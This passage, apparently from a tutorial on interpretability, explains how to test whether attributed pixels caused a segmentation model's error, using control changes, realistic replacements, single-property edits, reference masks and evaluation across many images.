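| error remains | error repaired | the attribution pointed to the wrong place |
| error remains | error remains | the cause is elsewhere, or several causes are each sufficient |

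The control is especially important for boundary errors. Pixel 7 of the strip has a foreground probability of 0.60, so lowering its logit by 0.41 corrects the label. Pixel 10, in the missed object, needs its logit raised by 3.48. Random changes will therefore correct many boundary errors but hardly any missed objects, so correcting the missed object is much stronger evidence than correcting a boundary error.

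It is better to replace the highlighted pixels with realistic content from a similar image than to black them out, because the black patch can itself change the model's prediction, as it can in a deletion test. The two replacements being compared should also alter the pixel values by a similar amount, since replacing a bright vessel with dark tissue is a larger change than replacing one patch of dark tissue with another.

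Changes inside $R$ are more informative when they alter one property at a time. Painting a bright, typical lesion over a missed one will probably make the segmenter mark it, but this only shows that the segmenter recognises typical lesions. If the segmenter marks the missed lesion when its contrast is raised but not when its edge is sharpened, low contrast is the likelier cause of the error. These changes can also reveal errors caused by missing evidence, which hiding pixels can't do.

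Confirming a repair requires a reference mask. Without one, we can see that the entropy in $R$ has fallen, but the segmenter may now assign high probability to the wrong label.

Reproducing the error can also help. If the segmenter labeled a cow it normally gets right as "horse" when the surroundings from the cow photograph were placed behind it, that would be much stronger evidence that those surroundings caused the original error.

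All of this explains one error in one image. To claim that a certain kind of content causes errors in general, a researcher would need to set the rule for choosing and replacing pixels in advance, apply it to many errors in new images, and report the share of errors repaired by changing the highlighted pixels and the share repaired by the control changes. The report should also include any new errors these changes cause in correct parts of the mask, and count them against the method.
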